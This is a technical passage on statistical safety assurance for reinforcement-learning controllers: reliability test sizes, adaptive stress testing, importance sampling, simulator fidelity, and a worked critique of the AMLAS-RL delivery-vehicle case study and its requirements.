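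As the last column shows, most of the saving is lost because it takes many encounters to produce enough policy failures. A policy that fails in 7 per cent of encounters needs about 4,270 encounters to produce 299 failures, and one that fails less often needs more. Engineers save effort only if they can provoke policy failures deliberately and those failures resemble the ones that occur in service.

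At 0.01 encounters an hour, 4,280 encounters would take 428,000 flight hours, or about 49 years for one drone flying nonstop. Even 42 encounters would take about six months. Most of the testing therefore has to happen in simulation or in staged encounters.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the policy is frozen and that the test encounters are independent and drawn at random from real use. If the policy keeps learning, each encounter tests a slightly different policy. The result doesn't apply to use in fog if none of the test encounters included fog.

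Test results can easily depend on one another. Suppose the 4,280 encounters come from 428 flights of ten encounters each, and the weather on each flight decides whether the policy passes or fails all ten. The test then gives only 428 independent results, which support a limit of about 7 × 10⁻³, ten times too high. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence. Its model has two unknown probabilities, the probability that a run fails and the probability that a run fails if the previous one did.

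Earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with the assessors' prior confidence. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that the drone's policy is at least ten times better than its limit. The worst case consistent with this belief is a 90 per cent chance that the failure rate is exactly 7 × 10⁻⁵ and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above the limit of 7 × 10⁻⁴. About 1,190 encounters without a failure then raise their confidence that the policy meets its limit to 95 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent confidence, they need about 4,670, which is more than the original test required. The assessors therefore have to justify their initial confidence, for example with a proof that covers part of the operating domain.

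### Searching for failures

Random tests of a good policy rarely produce a failure for developers to study. Search programs look for failures by choosing difficult conditions deliberately.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use RL to do this. A second learner, the adversary, controls disturbances such as the wind or the other pilot's manoeuvres. Its reward has three parts:

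- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not
- the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance it chose along the way.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary looks for the most likely route to a failure. Suppose the drone would fail after one gust that has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or after three consecutive gusts that each have a probability of 1 in 20. The logarithm for the single gust is −6.9 and the logarithms for the three gusts add up to −9.0, so the adversary chooses the single gust.

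Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X designed to replace the existing collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot who had been told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft.

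The figure of 18 per cent can't be read as a collision rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the adversary then chose the pilots' manoeuvres. When engineers ran about 6 million random encounters with a later prototype, 0.017 per cent ended in a near collision, about a thousandth of the share in the search. The 82 searches that found no near collision don't prove safety, because the adversary may have missed a failure.

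Later work extended the method to other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that an adversary trained by deep RL found failures that were more probable than those found by the tree search Lee and colleagues used, and did so more efficiently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method's use for maritime systems.

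Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead train a network to predict the probability that a policy will fail from a given starting condition. A finished policy fails too rarely to give the network enough failures to learn from, so they use records from earlier in training, when the policy failed more often. To search for a failure, they draw many random starting conditions, run the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

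Tests of the predictor used two tasks, with five policies trained by RL for each. In one, the policy drives a simulated car and fails if the car hits a wall. In the other, it keeps a simulated humanoid standing and fails if the humanoid falls. The median humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the policy was trained on. Finding a fall took an average of 77 hours by random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

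A search that concentrates on difficult conditions can miss failures in easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that a driving system that passes a critical test may fail a less critical one. For example, a policy that brakes correctly for an obstacle at 40 metres could ignore one at 60 metres if obstacles at that distance were rare in training. Testers should therefore include easy cases too.

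### Estimating how often rare failures occur

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures occur. A requirement such as 7 × 10⁻⁴ needs assessment testing. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) gives the relative error of a random test as about 1/√(nθ), where n is the number of runs and θ is the failure probability. With θ = 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 runs, the error is about 50 per cent.

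Importance sampling reduces the error by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for this. Each failure gets a weight:

w = probability of the condition in real use / probability of the condition in the test

Suppose strong gusts occur in 1 per cent of encounters, and the drone's policy fails in 4 per cent of those and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 4 × 10⁻⁴, so ten thousand random encounters would contain about four failures. If the testers put gusts in half the encounters, they see about 200 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is still 200 × 0.02/10,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁴, but the error falls to about 7 per cent. Random testing would need about 510,000 encounters to match that.

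The test may miss another kind of failure. Suppose the policy also fails in 1 of every 2,000 calm encounters, which raises its true failure rate to about 9 × 10⁻⁴. There is about an 8 per cent chance that none of these failures occurs in the test's 5,000 calm encounters. The testers would then report a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and accept a policy whose true rate exceeds the limit.

Uesato and colleagues use their predictor to choose the test conditions. They draw a random starting condition and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. If the predicted risk is 25 per cent, they keep the condition half the time and count a failure twice. If it is 1 per cent, they keep it one time in ten and count a failure ten times. A final scaling factor accounts for the discarded conditions. The table compares the search for one failure with the estimation of the rate to within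 a factor of three, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Task | Method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median of five policies) | Random | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| | Predictor | 5 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Estimate the rate | Random | 11,000 episodes | 510,000 episodes |
| | Predictor | 750 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

In the search, the median saving was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. In the estimation, it was only 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid. Unlike a search, which can stop at the first failure, an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that matters.

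A factor of three is also a wide margin. If the estimate for the drone is 4 × 10⁻⁴, the true rate could be 1.2 × 10⁻³. To claim a rate below 7 × 10⁻⁴, the engineers would need an estimate of at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

The method depends on the finished policy failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the policy has developed a new kind of failure, the predictor may assign a low risk to the conditions that cause it, and the test may miss it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside and using the random estimate if those tests produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

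Their predictor uses only the starting condition, but many failures depend on a sequence of disturbances. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a network to choose a disturbance at every step according to the current state. For example, the network learns to push a pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps.

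They tested four simulated systems, none of which they describe as trained by RL. Each estimate used 50,000 runs, and the table gives the average error over ten estimates:

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
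| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method is an older form of importance sampling that does not use the current state. On the pendulum, it learned to push in only one direction, so it missed the falls on the other side and estimated the failure rate at about half its true value. The new method's 6 per cent error is too small to measure precisely here, because the "true" rate is an estimate from 10 million random runs with about 196 failures and has an error of about 7 per cent.

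Recent work is meant to keep the savings without the risk of poor coverage. *Learned Control Variates* keeps the random sample and corrects the estimate with a classifier that takes little compute. Because the average correction is zero, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to certify the failure probability for a set of starting states. A contract between sub-policies needs this kind of evidence, but for the worst entry state instead of the average.

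### A reliability model based on use

Dong and colleagues estimate reliability by dividing the possible inputs into small cells. They combine the failure probability in each cell, λᵢ, with the probability that an input in real use falls in that cell, Opᵢ:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

The probabilities Opᵢ make up the operational profile. The earlier calculation for the drone in fog and clear air is the same sum with two cells. Because the cells are kept separate, engineers can change these probabilities without repeating the tests if the drone moves to a foggier coast, as long as the policy behaves the same way within each cell.

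The model is for classifiers, networks that assign a label to an input. It has four steps: divide the inputs into cells, estimate the profile from data, sample inputs within each cell to estimate its error rate, and combine the results with their uncertainties. It rests on seven assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal this distance.
2. The data represent real use.
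3. Every input in a cell has the same correct label.
4. The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
6. The estimates for the cells and their weights are independent.
7. When there are too many cells to test, choosing a sample of them is the main source of uncertainty.

The fourth assumption matters because most cells may contain no labelled data. In those cells, Dong and colleagues treat the network's own most common answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there.

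This may have affected their main example, which has 62,500 cells. The model gives an estimated error probability of 0.49 per cent, but the network got 1.8 per cent of the test points wrong. Dong and colleagues take the low error rate within cells as a sign that the network is robust. But if the test points represent real use, the error rate on those points estimates the same quantity as the model, so the difference needs an explanation.

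The upper confidence limit also looks too low. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and the published variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002, so the limit should be about 0.88 per cent, not the published 0.49 per cent. The published limit fits the formula only if the number labelled as the variance is the standard deviation.

For a control policy, the cells could be groups of similar encounters, and λᵢ could be the share of encounters in group i that end in a loss of separation. A simulator can measure the separation directly, so the assumptions about labels (1, 3 and 4) no longer matter. The assumptions about use and sampling remain. An encounter also has many more variables than a point on a plane. Dong and colleagues limit the number of cells by compressing images into a few features and testing a sample. Engineers would have to show that such features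 capture everything about an encounter that affects the risk, such as the other aircraft's direction of approach.

### The simulator as part of the evidence

A simulated encounter is evidence about the real drone only if the simulator is accurate enough. Dong and colleagues require engineers to justify the simulator's fidelity, cover enough scenarios and run at least some tests in the real world. Engineers have to check that the simulator accurately represents how the drone moves, what its sensors measure, how other pilots behave and how often each kind of encounter occurs.

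A simulator can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Lee and colleagues took their two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar data from across US airspace. But their simulated sensors had no noise, and their simulated pilots always obeyed the advice after a fixed delay, so their results could not include failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot ignoring advice.

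The difference between simulator and reality also has to enter the claim. If engineers reproduce real encounters in the simulator, then:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure but simulated success)

If they allow half the drone's limit, 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, for each term, they need about 8,560 simulated encounters without a failure, which are easy to run. But they also need about 8,560 real encounters in which the drone never fails when the simulator predicts success, twice as many as they would need without a simulator.

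Comparing simulated and real trials only by success or failure works better when failures are common. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to calculate a confidence interval for a robot's real performance from a few real trials and many simulated ones. One approach is to run some trials both in reality and in simulation, then correct the simulated failure rate by the difference between these pairs. Suppose a robot fails in 3 per cent of 10,000 simulations. In 200 paired trials, it fails four times only in reality and once only in simulation. The correction is (4 − 1)/200, or 1.5 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 4.5 per cent. At a failure rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴, 200 pairs would probably include no real failures to base a correction on.

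When failures are rare, engineers can compare distances instead, since every flight provides one. If they establish that the simulated closest approach is wrong by at most 15 metres, and the minimum separation is 100 metres, they can count every simulated approach within 115 metres as a loss of separation. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound, with a stated confidence, on the difference between a model's prediction and the average response of the noisier system it represents, for each state and command. More samples make the bound tighter. The errors can grow over an encounter, because a small difference in position may lead the policy to choose a different command.

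Simulators can also guide real tests. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* that failures in a simulator often do not transfer to the real system, while scenarios that look safe in simulation can cause severe failures in reality. Their method uses a few tests of the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, then selects scenarios that are likely to cause failures and differ from those already tested. The tasks included driving, a robot arm and a four-legged robot whose simulated version used an RL policy. With the same number of target tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives.

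This result is about the number of failures found, not the real failure rate. The "target" in the robot-arm task was a second simulator, so that task measured transfer between simulators.

### Training runs, retraining and withheld tests

Developers can train the same network twice with the same reward and get policies with different failure rates, because the initial weights and the training episodes depend on random numbers. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, the worst of five driving policies crashed about once in 200 episodes and the best about once in 2,700. The humanoid policies ranged from one fall in 60,000 episodes to one in 180,000. The requirement applies to the policy that will fly, so an average failure rate over several training runs doesn't show whether that policy meets it.

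If developers train several policies and keep the one with the best test result, that result is biased. If 20 policies all have a failure rate of exactly 7 × 10⁻⁴ and each takes the test of 4,280 encounters, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Testers should therefore test the chosen policy again on new encounters.

Retraining creates the same problem, because the old test results do not apply to the new policy. *Safety Case Templates* concludes that each software version of an autonomous vehicle needs some testing on the road. Before road testing, engineers can use a version of adaptive stress testing that runs the old and new systems in parallel and rewards the adversary when only the new one fails. This can reveal faults that retraining introduced, but it does not measure the new system's failure rate.

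Repeating the encounters that caused earlier failures is useful but not sufficient. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions from which their policies had failed during training. One of the five humanoid policies no longer failed from any of them but still fell from other starting conditions. Similarly, if developers know the test encounters and train the controller on them, even unintentionally, it can pass the test and still fail in other encounters.

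A separate team should choose the test encounters and withhold them from the developers until the policy is frozen. The developers need to know the requirement, the operating domain and the definition of a failure, but not the random seeds or the schedule of sensor faults. After a failed test, the testers can release the failures for debugging and draw new encounters for the next attempt.

The testers also have to count the attempts, because each one gives a policy at the limit another chance of passing. If they plan for up to 20 attempts and want to keep the total chance of accepting an unacceptable policy below 5 per cent, they can allow 0.25 per cent for each attempt. Each test then needs about 8,560 encounters without a failure, twice as many as if they planned only one attempt.

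## A complete example from hazard to test result

Imrie and colleagues tried out AMLAS-RL, their six-stage adaptation of AMLAS to reinforcement learning, on their simulated delivery vehicle. They published the requirements, reward, formulas and test results, so a reader can check each step against the one before.

### The vehicle and its three requirements

The vehicle has two independently driven wheels and carries goods to a destination. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie around it, and the simulator places everything at random before each mission. The zones stand for anything that could damage the goods, such as radiation or magnetism. Sixteen range sensors detect the destination, 16 detect the zones and 16 detect the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep whatever it does, so no mission can last longer than 250 timesteps.

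In Stage 1, the engineers set the scope and allocate safety requirements to the RL component. They used domain knowledge to set a minimum success rate of 60 per cent, and a HAZOP study to find how much time in the zones endangers the goods. They also noted that recovering a damaged vehicle is risky for the operators. This led to three requirements:

- **SR1:** The vehicle reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
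- **SR2:** The vehicle never stays in an unsafe zone for more than 20 timesteps.
- **SR3:** It "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

In Stage 2, the engineers adopted these unchanged as requirements for the RL component. They told the developers that SR2 and SR3 can conflict with reaching the goal, since the shortest route may cross a zone or pass close to the obstacle.

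### Plans, reward and policy

In the original AMLAS, Stage 3 produces requirements for the training data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. An RL developer has no fixed dataset, so Imrie and colleagues apply these properties to the simulator and how training uses it. The simulated sensor readings must match those in service, the simulated physics must be right, and training must cover the operating domain and revisit situations often enough for the controller to learn from them. They consider that the Safety-Gymnasium simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly. That is reasonable for a vehicle that exists only in simulation, but they would need new evidence for the physical robot they plan to use next.

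Stage 3 also produces three plans. The training plan ends each episode at the goal, at a collision or after 500 timesteps. This limit is twice the energy supply, to encourage exploration. The developers' own test plan has 1,000 trials with random placement. A separate team writes the verification plan and withholds it from the developers. This plan has 500 random trials, 250 trials that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and 5,000 trials to build a Markov model.

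In Stage 4, the developers trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method suited to continuous commands such as wheel speeds. DDPG trains two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the return from taking an action in a given state. The actor, which becomes the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimated returns. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal. The intended penalties are 0.1 for each timestep in a zone and 10 for a collision.

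The penalty for one collision therefore equals the penalty for 100 timesteps in the zones. If the goal is 2 metres away and each metre of progress earns 1 point, the whole journey earns 2 points, and 20 timesteps in the zones would cancel them. The penalty for the 21st timestep is no larger than for the first, although SR2 sets its limit there. Running out of energy carries no penalty.

### The test results

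Stage 5 is independent verification. The table combines its results with the developers' own:

| | Developers' tests | Random verification trials | Starts near the obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of energy (calculated) | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |
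| Mean timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

In the developers' tests, successful missions finished with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 timesteps. The calculated row follows from the test plan, under which a trial can end only at the goal, at the obstacle or when the energy runs out.

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the overall results agree with the requirements, but that the vehicle fails SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle. They advise returning to Stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans.

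The vehicle therefore never reached Stage 6, in which engineers would test the policy as part of the whole delivery mission. They would record the sequence of states before each failure and look for signs of reward hacking, such as repeatedly driving in reverse, which could damage the goods. If the vehicle crashed, they might use the record to find the action immediately before the fault, then add a shield to override such actions. They may need to look several steps further back, though, because the last action may come too late to prevent the crash, as with the braking car that coasts twice.

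### Do the results support the requirements?

The 60.2 per cent success rate does not show that the policy meets SR1. With 1,000 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 63 per cent. A policy with a true success rate of 58 per cent would score at least 60.2 per cent in about one such test in twelve. Even if the 5,000 trials for the Markov model also used random placement, pooling them with the other 1,500 random trials would give a 95 per cent lower limit of only 59.4 per cent.

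The tests near the obstacle do not establish that the vehicle fails SR1 either. A policy that succeeds in exactly 60 per cent of such missions would score 57.6 per cent or less in about a quarter of 250-trial tests. It is also unclear whether SR1 applies to these missions separately. The simulator can place the vehicle at any free position, so the random trials include some starts near the obstacle. If SR1 concerns the average over all missions, the vehicle could meet it with a success rate of 57.6 per cent in the difficult ones. Sending the design back was still the right decision, because the developers have to show that the vehicle meets its requirements.

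SR1 is partly a performance target, since a late delivery does not necessarily hurt anyone. The safety concern is the one-third of vehicles that run out of energy. If a vehicle stops inside a zone, the trial and its timestep count end, but the goods stay in the zone until somebody fetches them. The published exposure figures leave out that time.

Another problem with SR2 is that it omits the word "cumulative", although the HAZOP study found a substantial risk from a cumulative total of around 20 timesteps or more. A vehicle that spends 15 timesteps in each of three zones, 45 in total, therefore satisfies the literal wording. SR2 also permits exactly 20 timesteps, which leaves no margin below the level the study identified as dangerous.

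The third problem, raised earlier, is that the test results include only a mean. The vehicle spent a total of 15,940 timesteps in the zones across the developers' 1,000 trials, so anywhere from 0 to 759 of those missions could have exceeded 20 timesteps.

However, a mean can show that some missions broke the limit. Near the obstacle, the total was 250 missions × 23.48 timesteps = 5,870 timesteps. If three missions had spent all 250 timesteps in the zones and the other 247 had stayed at the limit of 20, the total would have been only 5,690, so at least four missions must have exceeded the limit.

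SR3 is ambiguous. Read literally, it could mean that the vehicle avoids a collision with a probability of only 0.1. It could also mean that the chance of any collision over all the vehicle's missions is at most 0.1. At the 5.4 per cent rate from the random verification trials, that chance would exceed 0.1 after two missions. The model-checking formula suggests that SR3 is meant to limit the chance of a collision to 10 per cent on each mission.

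On that reading, the developers' tests support SR3. A rate of 7.56 per cent cannot be exact for 1,000 trials, because it would mean 75.6 collisions. If the count was 76, a policy exactly at the 10 per cent limit would have 76 or fewer collisions less than 1 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker near the obstacle, where 19 of 250 missions ended in a collision. The same policy would have 19 or fewer about 12 per cent of the time.

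Imrie and colleagues do not derive the 10 per cent limit from a limit on harm to the operators. At the 10 per cent limit, the operators of a fleet that carried out 200 missions a day would have to recover 20 damaged vehicles daily. To judge whether this is acceptable, the engineers would need to estimate how often a recovery injures someone.

### Formulas that reverse the requirements

The Markov model uses a variable m to describe the mission. According to its definition, m = 2 means that the vehicle has hit the obstacle and m = 3 means that it has reached the goal. The printed properties are:

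- C1, for SR1: P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6
- C2, for SR3: P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1
- R0, for time in unsafe zones: R[U m = 2]

C1 therefore requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions, and C2 requires it to reach the goal in at most 10 per cent. In the accompanying text, m = 2 means reaching the goal, so the definition and the properties probably use opposite numbering. The published results, 60.4 per cent success and 5.8 per cent collisions, meet C1 and C2 only if the labels are swapped.

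In the notation used earlier for the drone, with the definition of m unchanged, the first two properties would be:

P≥0.6[F m = 3] and P≤0.1[F m = 2]

R0 needs a new definition as well as a new label. Expected exposure "until the goal" is usually defined as infinite if the vehicle might never reach the goal, and in about 40 per cent of missions it never does. R0 should count timesteps until the mission ends in any way, and it needs a limit if it is to test a requirement.

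The reward formula appears to contain a similar mistake. It subtracts a cost c from the reward for progress r:

R = r − c, where c = −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 in a collision

Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so the vehicle would gain 0.1 points for each timestep in a zone and 10 for a crash. A vehicle that sat in a zone for 250 timesteps would earn 25 points, compared with 2 for the 2-metre delivery.

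This too is probably a misprint, because the text describes the cost as a penalty and the trained vehicle usually avoids the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues refer readers to a code repository for details of the models. Checking the signs in the training code and the labels in the model-checking files would settle both questions.

Even if the code is correct, a reviewer who traces SR1 to C1 and then to the definition of m will find that the definition describes a collision. All the links are present, but following them does not show whether each formula means the same as the requirement above it. Engineers can check this by writing out two short missions by hand, one that ends at the goal and one that ends at the obstacle. C1 should accept a vehicle that always produces the first and reject one that always produces the second. Calculating the reward for a single step into a zone would also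 expose the wrong sign.

### What the policy and the model leave out

The policy's 48 inputs include neither the remaining energy nor the time already spent in the zones. It receives the same readings whether it has 200 units of energy left or 20, so it cannot choose a shorter route when energy is low. It also cannot start avoiding zones more carefully after 15 timesteps of exposure. Adding both quantities as inputs would remove this limitation, which more training would not do.

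The Markov model's state contains m, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. Since energy falls by one each timestep, it also shows how much time has passed. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 trials are in a particular state with 200 units left, and 30 of them move to a state B. The model gives that move a probability of 0.3, so it also predicts that 30 of the 100 trials will move to B. If the team recorded energy at every timestep and estimated all the probabilities this way, the model's success rate equals the share of the 5,000 trials that reached the goal.

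The model-checking results would then be more test results and would not give the kind of upper bound that Bacci and Parker calculate by covering the worst state in every cell. The model could still help engineers find situations from which the vehicle often fails. To check SR2, they would have to add a counter for timesteps spent in the zones, because the current state records only whether the vehicle is in a zone.

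### Requirements that tests can check

A revised set of requirements could be:

| | Requirement | Passing result in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| SR1, delivery | The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions | At least 626 successes |
| SR2, exposure | The goods spend a total of 20 or more timesteps in unsafe zones in at most 1 per cent of missions | At most 4 missions that reach 20 timesteps |
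| SR3, collision | The vehicle hits the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions | At most 84 collisions |

Each requirement applies separately to missions with random placement and to missions that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. A vehicle at the limit of a requirement would pass the test for that requirement less than 5 per cent of the time. For SR2, the count continues until somebody unloads or recovers the goods, so a vehicle that runs out of energy in a zone counts as a violation unless the engineers can show that recovery is quick enough. The 1 per cent limit is an example, and the hazard study would have to justify the real one.

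The developers' results would fail the SR1 test, with 602 successes, but pass the SR3 test, with roughly 76 collisions. A policy with a true success rate of 65 per cent would pass the SR1 test about 95 per cent of the time. Showing that a rate of 60.4 per cent exceeds 60 per cent would take about 40,000 trials for even a 50 per cent chance of passing, so improving the policy is more practical.

These changes belong in Stages 1 and 2, before the stage to which Imrie and colleagues return. In the original AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to reconsider the requirements after a failed verification. The engineers should justify any change by the hazards, since relaxing a limit to match the test results would defeat its purpose.

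### A safety case written after training

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) applies AMLAS to a policy that other researchers had already trained. The policy controls a Quanser QCar, a scale-model car, at a four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to four cars approach at once, and the other cars may drive cautiously or aggressively.

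The hazard analysis produced two safety goals, to prevent collisions and to prevent unintended acceleration. Sivakumar derived two system requirements from them: the car must start to slow down if it detects a coming collision, and it must not cross while another car is in the collision area. Neither refers to acceleration, and the first doesn't specify how hard the car must brake, so a car that brakes too gently to stop in time could meet that requirement.

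One requirement is that the policy must avoid a collision at least 96 per cent of the time. This is easier to test than SR3, but the safety case cites results from only four scenarios. If each scenario was run once, a policy that crashed half the time would have a 6 per cent chance of passing all four. To support a rate of at least 96 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the car would need to complete 74 independent crossings without a collision, drawn from the full range of traffic.

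Sivakumar used only Stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS because development was already complete. This made it possible to document an existing system, but the safety case omits the verification stage, in which an independent team looks for failures. For the delivery vehicle, that stage revealed the extra time spent in unsafe zones near the obstacle. A team that starts with a finished policy can still run such tests, since they do not require access to its training.

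### A safety argument that includes failure

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed a more general argument for systems that may continue to learn in service. To support the claim that such a system is acceptably safe, engineers must show four things:

- Its current configuration is safe.
- It can change its behaviour safely as it learns.
- If it cannot do so, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
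- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for these claims to later work. They argue that traditional safety methods have limited use for such systems, because a policy that learns in service may change its decisions over time. This argument applies less to the delivery vehicle if its weights stay fixed after training, because its test results then continue to apply in the same conditions. Its developers would need evidence about changes in behaviour only when they retrained it.

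The fail-safe claims show that the vehicle's requirements do not specify what it should do when it can no longer complete a mission safely. Stopping protects the vehicle from the obstacle, but if it stops in a zone, the goods remain exposed. A suitable fail-safe state would be standing still outside every zone.

Bragg and Habli also recommend leading indicators, which are measurements that give warning before an accident. For this vehicle, these could be the remaining energy and the number of timesteps already spent in the zones. Suppose a backup controller can get the vehicle out of any zone within 6 timesteps. To keep total exposure at or below 19 timesteps, a monitor would have to trigger a takeover by the 13th timestep of exposure and while the vehicle still has at least 6 units of energy. The verification team could then start trials inside the zones, with 13 timesteps already counted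 and 6 units of energy left, and check that the backup controller gets the vehicle out in time.
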